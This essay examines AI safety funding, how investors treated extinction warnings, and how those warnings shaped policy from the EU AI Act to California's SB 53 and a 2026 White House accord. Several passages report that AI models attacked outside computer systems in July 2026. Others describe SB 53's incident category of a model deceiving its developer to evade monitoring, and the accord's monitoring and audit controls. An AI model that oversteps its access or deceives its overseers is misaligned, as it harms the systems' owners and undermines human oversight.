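Unlike people answering a poll, donors, governments and investors have to commit money to their beliefs about AI. In a 1993 thesis, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a belief about a future technology leads to spending. Someone promises, for example, that a new kind of membrane will transform the chemical industry. Once enough people find the promise plausible, it becomes a requirement, because a ministry or company that ignores it risks being left behind. Researchers then receive money to hire staff and open laboratories. The laboratories make the original promise seem more plausible, and the people in them make new promises. Van Lente called this a promise-requirement cycle.

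Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers treated the forecast as a timetable and spent heavily to meet it, which helped make it true. In 2006 Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed research of this kind, which they called the sociology of expectations. They argued that people use expectations to attract investment and decide who does what, as well as to describe the future.

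A threat can start the same cycle. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a post archived on the reference site Longterm Wiki, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy writes that many experts predict smarter-than-human systems within a decade, and calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". But while chipmakers wanted Moore's forecast to come true, safety researchers hope to prevent the event they are warning about. New institutes and jobs make the warning look established whatever the institutes find, but only their findings can make it more or less warranted.

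### From $10 million to more than $1 billion

In January 2015, days after the Future of Life Institute released an open letter asking for research on safe AI, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to pay for some. That July, the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, later became the largest donor. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post quoted by Longterm Wiki. According to Longterm Wiki, the total up to 2024 was about $336 million, or 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given away.

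Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and its staff said it might give away as much as $1 billion that year. In September they offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change their own probabilities about AI, so they were willing to pay for a refutation. FTX went bankrupt in November. By then the fund had committed more than $130 million to various causes, and some recipients never got their money. Six months later the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind still signed the extinction statement, which suggests that donations were not the main thing keeping the warnings credible. However, other donors had kept giving, and ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime.

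Governments then began to pay too. In April 2023 Britain promised £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. The companies are therefore funding some of the research on their own products. In the United States, the government agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for research on controlling and understanding AI.

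Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that it directed over $200 million that year, across all causes, from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security, and training and recruiting researchers. The organisation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

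Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. The surge came after the July intrusions but before Jacob Coxon resigned, so the publicity he attracted cannot explain it. Coefficient Giving says it had spent a year and a half changing its methods to "act at the speed the situation demands". This fits van Lente's cycle well, since a belief that time was short had become a requirement to give money away faster.

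Manifund, a platform for public grants, has estimated how much the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and how much, as of November 1, they expected to give in 2026.

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
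| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller donors | $32 million | $138 million |
| Sum | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The sums are rough. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own because it includes a second fund. Some money is counted twice because donors give to one another, and some may never be paid out. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising safety grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. But Coefficient Giving's own figure nearly tripled, so the total almost certainly rose steeply.

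Part of the growth in AI safety funding may come from the rising valuations of AI companies rather than from donors becoming more worried about AI risk. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give away when investors value the company more highly. The same is true of any donor who holds shares in AI companies.

Some recipients go on to influence later decisions, as the cycle predicts. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's principal supporters. In 2026 the fund's organisers included FAR.AI in a panel of nine organisations that they consult about disputed grants. The panel has no veto, and it makes sense to consult people who know the subject, but they are unlikely to call the whole subject a mistake. Coefficient Giving also pays for measurements of AI progress. Epoch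 AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from it in October 2026. Epoch AI's data could in principle show progress slowing, which would weaken the case for hurrying.

### What to compare the totals with

Nobody seems to have compiled a similar total for research on harms that AI is already causing. The closest figure comes from Humanity AI, a programme that ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced in October 2025. They promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, education, jobs, culture and security. That is $100 million a year, about 5% of Manifund's total for 2026.

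This comparison makes research on present harms look less well funded than it is. Universities and public research councils pay for much of the work on bias and privacy from their ordinary budgets, which lists of AI donors leave out. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more ethics papers than safety papers at major conferences between 2020 and 2025. That would be surprising if ethics researchers had only a twentieth of the money, although most of the new safety money arrived too late to affect those papers. The categories overlap too, since the OpenAI Foundation's safety programme includes AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers other causes, such as animal welfare.

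Spending on AI is far larger. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and similar companies were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, chips and other infrastructure. Even at $200 billion, the donors' $1.85 billion would be less than 1% of that. But data centres also run ordinary services, and the donors' total leaves out the safety researchers whom AI companies employ. Neither figure includes political spending. The ratio also doesn't show that safety research is underfunded, because salaries cost much less than chips. Whether it is underfunded depends on what another million dollars of research would achieve.

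### Writing for the funder

The creators of ImageNet avoided the vocabulary of AI, but by 2023 the incentive had reversed. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues write in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026) that countless entrepreneurs, academics and charities suddenly had to present their work as advancing or criticising AI to get money. They give no count or example, but donors' published funding calls show what applicants are responding to.

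Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) tells the university's researchers about $10–30 million that Coefficient Giving is offering for "Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI". It warns them that this is not a call for new AI tools to improve particular health outcomes, so a malaria specialist applying for the money has to explain how advanced AI will change the prospects of people in poor countries. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders of new safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Its software rejects submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so someone who studies biased hiring software would have to connect it to a catastrophe before anyone read her proposal. In an earlier call, described in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, the organisation offered about $40 million for work in 21 named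 research areas, which gave applicants terms they could use to describe their work.

Donors have preferences about tone too. The Future of Life Institute, which pays people to make media about AI, told applicants in September 2026 that it was prioritising media about the industry's "race-to-replace", escalating harms and loss of control. The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, do not want to support work that would inflame public debate, and in October they withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. Donors also change their own wording. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, has renamed its "AI Safety Science" programme "Science of Trustworthy AI".

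These calls do not show whether applicants changed their research or only its description. Donors may want applicants to change what they study, but redescribing the same work wastes everybody's time. No known study isolates the effect of framing on grants, though one would be easy to design. A donor could describe a project to half of its evaluators as protection against loss of control, and to the other half as a way to make software more reliable. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, received 581 applications in its first round and funded 33, which would have been enough for a small trial.

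### Whether warnings make AI companies richer

Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus argued that a decade of "Doomer" talk had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Whenever its proponents warn of extinction, he wrote, "VCs toss in billions more." Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also treats the danger as an advertisement for the technology's power. Serazio makes much the same case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

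Vertesi and colleagues argue more broadly that five debates act as "decoys", which occupy critics while a small group of companies and financiers accumulates money and power. The debates are about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, how it will disrupt work, whether it is safe and how to regulate it. A decoy can work even if nobody intended it to, and the critics' attention helps the industry grow. In the safety debate, executives describe AGI as both inevitable and dangerous, and conclude that companies like theirs are best placed to manage it. Vertesi and colleagues add that some companies use talk of safety to distinguish themselves in front of investors.

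They present no investment data, and their theory, like the charge that every warning serves the industry, fits almost anything that companies or critics do. Marcus's claim is narrower and does make a prediction. A company's market value can be written as

value = yearly revenue × the price investors pay per dollar of revenue

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $65 billion in September 2026 and was valued at $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November. Investors were paying about $27 per dollar of annual revenue. Revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, and at a constant price per dollar of revenue, that growth alone would have multiplied the company's value by 12. If Marcus is right, warnings should raise the price per dollar, making a company that warns loudly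 worth more than an equally capable, equally fast-growing rival that doesn't. Nobody has a large enough sample of such companies to test this.

The claim fits Anthropic's early years best. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. All three also funded work on the dangers of AI, and fear of badly built AI was probably one reason they backed a company that promised to build it carefully. The two rounds came to less than 1% of the record $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But a start-up with no revenue depends on its first investors. Coefficient Giving now tries to avoid this overlap by donating its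 shares in AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

Later investors could read about the danger in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned. American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure protects them if shareholders sue, so these passages are weak evidence that Anthropic was using the danger to attract investors.

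The length of Anthropic's risk section also proves little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, but the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, came from a quantum-computing company. The founders' letter to shareholders is closer to what the critics describe, because danger and power appear together in it as reasons to invest. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the letter's statement that "To build AI is to harness cognition itself" and says the company presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks.

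Investors also had reasons to see the warnings as bad for business. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister in Britain, responded by calling for a treaty on superintelligence. In the United States, according to Lichtenberg, Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Either measure could stop Anthropic from selling its most advanced products. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because the company has a legal duty to balance profit against the benefit of humanity. An early investor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) worried instead that customers were noticing how much they spent on Claude. In the same article, another company's chief executive called the risk that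 businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential."

*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's value fell short of the $2 trillion analysts had anticipated. It might have been expected to exceed that figure if September's warnings had made investors keener. But the shortfall does not show that the warnings did harm, because investors were also worried about the industry's debts, a scandal at Nvidia and a new Congress hostile to data centres. SpaceX went public in June at $1.75 trillion with 38 pages of risk factors, compared with Anthropic's 93, but it also had a successful rocket business to attract investors.

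*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closest to a statistical test. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025, sorted their topics into seven kinds of risk, and measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the news about each kind. If investors care about a risk, shares more exposed to it should earn different returns. Only the category labelled "misinformation" had a reliable effect. The shares most exposed to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least exposed, after adjustment for other known influences.

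The label is misleading, because coverage in that category peaked with news about regulation, such as the EU's AI Act. Shen's interpretation is that investors want extra return for holding shares that lose value when AI policy is uncertain. The category that would include loss of control has no usable measure, because none of the newspaper's topics matched it well enough. The data end in December 2025, so they miss Coxon's warning, and they cover only publicly traded companies, so they leave out the venture capitalists Marcus had in mind.

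## From credible claim to public policy

A donor or an investor can act on a warning without explaining why, but an official has to defend the decision in public. On March 30, 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing read out Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development stopped, and people in the room laughed. Seven weeks later, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs. By September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz had called the same danger "scary as hell".

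Even when officials can repeat a claim without ridicule, they need a department that can act on it. No department is responsible for human extinction, but many are responsible for weapons, computer security or product testing. A warning redescribed in those terms can go to a department that already has the staff and legal powers to deal with it. Somebody also has to propose a measure, such as a test, a report or a ban. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that proposals often wait years for a "policy window", when a pressing problem coincides with a favourable political mood. Officials tend to keep the parts of a warning that they know how to handle, so the resulting law can be much narrower than the original warning.

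### Extinction becomes "catastrophic harm"

On September 13, 2023, Ursula von der Leyen read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as evidence that stories of catastrophic AI were already affecting political decisions. The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted the next year, refers to "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models and does not use the word "extinction." The examples in its preamble include biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, problems of human control, and discrimination. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the sentence, chaired one of the groups that drafted a code of practice for these models. The finished code lists loss of control among four risks that its signatories must assess.

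Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It mentioned biotechnology, cybersecurity and the difficulty of aligning AI with human intentions, along with bias and privacy. It did not mention extinction or impose any obligations.

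The British and American governments announced institutes to test advanced models. The American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already wrote technical standards and ran measurement laboratories. An official could support testing whether a model could help someone make bioweapons without having any opinion about superintelligence, just as a researcher could work on the cleaning robot problems in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" without having one.

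Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, challenged the summit's priorities during her visit. Tech Policy Press quotes her question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order (published on govinfo) in which he criticized discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. The order also required companies to report their safety tests of very large models. Tech Policy Press describes safety as a "boundary object", something that different communities can cooperate on without agreeing about what it means. The lack of an agreed meaning helped both groups while the order lasted, but it also allowed a later government to keep one group's concerns and drop the other's.

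### Two Californian bills

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it. Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing "distinctly alarmist" and quote a passage about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But the harms it defined were fairly specific, and extinction was not one of them. Tech Policy Press also objected that a model could satisfy SB 1047 and still fail the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered discrimination. Software that rejected every female job applicant would be an example.

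Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Loss of control | Implied, through serious harm by a model acting with limited human oversight | Named, as a model "evading the control" of its developer or user |
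| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent such harm, be able to shut a model down, hire yearly auditors | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Findings | Future AI could help people create weapons of mass destruction | Cite an expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto |
| Supporters | Hinton, Bengio, Musk; Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Anthropic endorsed it |
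| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Fei-Fei Li | Several technology trade groups |

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that SB 1047 applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public false confidence while smaller models did harm. He then asked Fei-Fei Li and two other scholars to lead a study. Their report recommended transparency and independent checks, and Wiener rewrote his proposal based on those recommendations.

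SB 53 is more explicit about machines escaping control than SB 1047, the bill Newsom rejected. The incidents that developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. SB 53 dropped the duties that companies disliked most, including the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and much of the legal liability. If officials had rejected SB 1047 because its warnings sounded like science fiction, one would expect the new bill to have dropped the warnings instead. Li's involvement probably also helped, because she had opposed SB 1047 and nobody could easily call her a doomer.

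### "Security" replaces "safety"

The American government was moving the other way. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order. At a summit in Paris three weeks later, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days after that, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The British government said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

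In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without adding "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept the centre working on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

In July the administration published its AI Action Plan. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one of the accompanying orders required agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality". Another sped up data centre construction. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But it called for research on interpreting and controlling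 AI systems, which is close to what people worried about extinction had requested.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was still attacking the people who gave the warnings in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to capture regulators and blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws. In the documents, the ethics community lost more than its opponents who feared catastrophe, although the new names and speeches sounded like a defeat for those opponents. Every version kept weapons and cyberattacks, but the British institute publicly set aside discrimination, which had been a central concern of Biden's order.

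### From "hoax" to accord

By the summer of 2026, Trump had already moved some way towards overseeing AI. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed an order on advanced AI on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony for a similar one because of his own doubts. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting computer systems from outside threats. The order presented advanced AI mainly as something to protect from adversaries. At least five weeks later, companies disclosed that their own models had attacked outside systems.

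After Jacob Coxon's resignation, politicians began to discuss extinction openly. IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026) reports that Democratic Senator Mark Kelly said Washington needed to wake up, and that Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. Cruz spoke of legislation on "catastrophic risks", while Bernie Sanders wanted a pause. Lichtenberg adds that a Labour MP in Britain proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quotes a House Democrat saying that Congress should "act with urgency".

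While Trump was calling the danger from AI a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took it seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that other Republicans dismissed the warnings as an attempt to make money.

One of Trump's political advisers also wrote a memo that presented effective altruism as a fringe, cultish movement and placed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at its foundation. The memo, obtained by Curi and Caputo (2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*), was circulating in the White House before the midterm elections. It accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. Amodei denies belonging to the movement. The memo attacked the people issuing warnings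 without giving reasons to think AI was safe. By then Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for slower development, so discrediting Amodei could not remove the warning from the debate.

Trump invited Amodei to dinner that Sunday, two days after a federal appeals court ruled against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the month, Amodei had warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet, according to *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (Finley, 2026). On Tuesday, September 29, Amodei and leaders from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president.

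*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. A committee of the company's board should oversee everyone involved.

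The accord uses the word "alignment", once a specialist term on internet forums. Trump signed it three weeks after saying he was not worried about extinction. It leaves out discrimination and jobs, which Biden's order had covered, and contains no request to slow down. It acknowledges that laws may make sense eventually but creates none. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

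Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities. According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the force is also meant to prevent excessive rules. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the group adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of the vice-chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had attributed the alarm over Coxon to "one well-written tweet".

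*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the six companies agreed to in December. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the commitments remain voluntary. Still, a company that has hired no auditor by January will have visibly broken a promise, which was not possible under the Bletchley declaration.

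The new official vocabulary may make warnings harder to state. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. That includes software that recommends films, so a demand to prohibit superintelligence, such as the Future of Life Institute's in 2025, could be taken as a demand to prohibit that software too. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order gives agencies no date for switching. In December, when Trump remarked that the technology "might be too super", federal agencies were still using both terms, according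 to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In 2024, a national standards committee had already listed the possibility that AI would copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans, but a technical committee can publish such a sentence without committing the leadership to it. Once a claim has appeared in Qiushi, officials throughout the party can safely repeat it, though neither they nor any company is required to act on it.

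### How companies define safety

The accord closely resembles what AI companies had already been saying about themselves. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept the relevant pages from the top results. They coded what each document covered and how its language gave some people authority over others.

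The researchers found that the companies treat responsibility and accountability differently. Responsibility concerns future conduct and is shared by almost everyone: developers should test, users should not trust a chatbot too much, and governments should cooperate. Accountability means that somebody has to explain and answer for harm that has already occurred, but the documents say little about who that would be. They present safety as a continuing cycle of testing, release, feedback and repair. One OpenAI document says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", which is true, but also gives the company a reason to release a model before knowing everything it can do.

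These documents contain all the main elements of the accord: internal teams, board committees, outside evaluators and continuous monitoring. Neither the accord nor the companies specify who pays if the controls fail, which is the accord's main omission. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases, but added that leaving some of the most consequential decisions to companies alone would be undemocratic.

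De and colleagues also examine the companies' comparisons. Anthropic likened AI testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and test flights for new aircraft. Google used a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet, an example much like the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A government inspector can close a reactor or ground an aircraft, but an auditor hired under the accord has no comparable power, so the nuclear and aviation comparisons support stricter rules than the companies have accepted.

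This kind of analysis depends heavily on the reader's judgement, and De and colleagues did not compare AI companies with, say, drug companies, which might write about safety in the same way. The documents they studied predate the accord, so they cannot show that the companies dictated its terms. But the companies had already written a definition, and a government in a hurry will tend to adopt an existing one.

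### Witnesses, lobbyists and donors

Companies can also explain their definition to legislators in person. At the hearing where Blumenthal questioned Altman, two of the three witnesses worked for companies, OpenAI and IBM, and the third was Gary Marcus. Altman asked for regulation, but he also testified that the benefits of the tools released so far "vastly outweigh the risks" (quoted by De and colleagues). In July, the same subcommittee's witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who all worried about catastrophe. That September, the Senate majority leader invited 22 people to a closed forum on AI, and about half of them ran or had run technology companies. The other attendees included civil rights leaders, trade unionists and researchers on algorithmic harm.

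OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that companies and their trade associations employed 85% of the people who lobbied on AI in 2023. Many of them represented banks, hospitals or film studios with no interest in superintelligence. The companies that build the most advanced models spent little at first. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying across all issues in 2024.

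Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a donor concerned about catastrophic AI risk, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

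These sums are better evidence of who can get a hearing than of who wins. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, though much of the industry had wanted the ban. Almost three months later, Newsom signed SB 53. Money may matter more while a bill is being drafted, when a lobbyist can remove an audit requirement that few voters have heard of.

### Whether talk of AGI distorts government

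The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, thinks that expecting AGI does damage. Believing that AGI is inevitable and imminent gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" about the systems people already use. The same belief can justify almost any sacrifice. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has argued that people will not organise to solve climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AI solve it. Nobody can test a promise like this, because AGI by definition does not yet have the limits of existing systems.

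The institute adds that warnings of extinction, like promises, make AI seem all-powerful, encourage the US to race China for it, and reduce the debate to whether development should go faster or slower. It gives the example of the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed to meet its own goals.

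Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. He argues that fear of AGI depends on three mistaken beliefs: that a machine's intelligence can be general and unlimited, that it will develop its own goals and a wish to survive, and that superior intelligence would give it power over the physical world. In his view, governments should regulate particular uses of AI through the laws that already cover them, such as those on medicine, weapons or copyright.

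Events have weakened some of these arguments. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that the promise of AGI hid how shallow existing models were, and doubted that mathematics tests showed much about their abilities. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mueller's second mistake also matters less than it seems, because the models that attacked outside computers in July needed only a task and a way round the rules, not a wish to survive.

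The institute's point about governments is harder to dismiss, because discrimination did disappear from the main federal documents between 2023 and 2026 while weapons and alignment remained. But Trump's officials, who regarded concerns about discrimination as ideological, removed it. Many of them also scorned talk of extinction, so it is hard to blame warnings about extinction for the removal.

Those who want governments to prepare early reply that laws take a long time to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025, more than four years later. If there is even a modest chance of very dangerous systems within four years, a government that waits for proof before drafting laws will probably be too late. The California report that led to SB 53 made the related argument that nobody needed to see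 a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. That comparison assumes a good deal, because nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of AI the way physicists could calculate a bomb's yield.

The argument for preparation is strongest for measures that are useful even if AGI never arrives. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and staff who can test models would help a government deal with fraud or cyberattacks this year. The argument is weaker for a ban or a race, because both are harmful if the forecast is wrong. Mueller and the AI Now Institute could accept most of SB 53 without accepting the AGI forecasts that lead some people to support it.

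### What moved governments

The extinction statement cannot have caused Britain to set up its AI taskforce, which was announced a month earlier, in April 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out by then, and ministers could try them. The statement did come before the Bletchley summit and von der Leyen's speech. It certainly supplied language, since von der Leyen quoted it word for word, but it is much less clear whether Britain would have held a summit without it.

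AI policy depends on politics as well as on evidence of danger. In 2025, officials in Washington and London dropped the word "safety" even though models were improving quickly. A January report led by Bengio and commissioned by the Bletchley summit had also described growing evidence of risks. Trump's election explains the American change better than any technical development does. It explains the British change only indirectly, because Britain's Labour government had been in office since July 2024 and was probably trying to stay on good terms with Washington.

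In January 2025, just before Vance's speech, the Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a model that rivalled the best American ones at apparently low cost. But either side can cite rivalry with China. Tech Policy Press notes that American limits on chip exports to China count as both competition and safety measures. In September 2026, reporters asked Trump about extinction, and he said his worry was losing the race, according to IT之家. That worry helps explain why the accord was voluntary and included no request to slow down. The Qiushi essay weakens the argument that China will ignore the danger whatever America does, but officials in Washington could reasonably want to see a Chinese rule before relying on the essay.

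In California much less changed between the two bills. The author, the governor and the main danger were the same, no AI disaster occurred in between, and the description of the danger was no more convincing. But the second bill imposed lighter duties, respected scholars had endorsed its approach, and Trump had left a gap in federal policy that a Democratic governor might want to fill. Because these three changes came together, nobody can say which one persuaded Newsom.

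The summer's incidents had the clearest influence on the 2026 accord. Its clause about models that hack or gain access in unintended ways describes what Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each reported, and Mascellino connects the two. Nothing in the accord corresponds as closely to Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon probably affected the timing. The incidents were public by early August, yet Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) attributes the growing calls for rules to the warnings of two Anthropic researchers in September, and the accord followed within three weeks.

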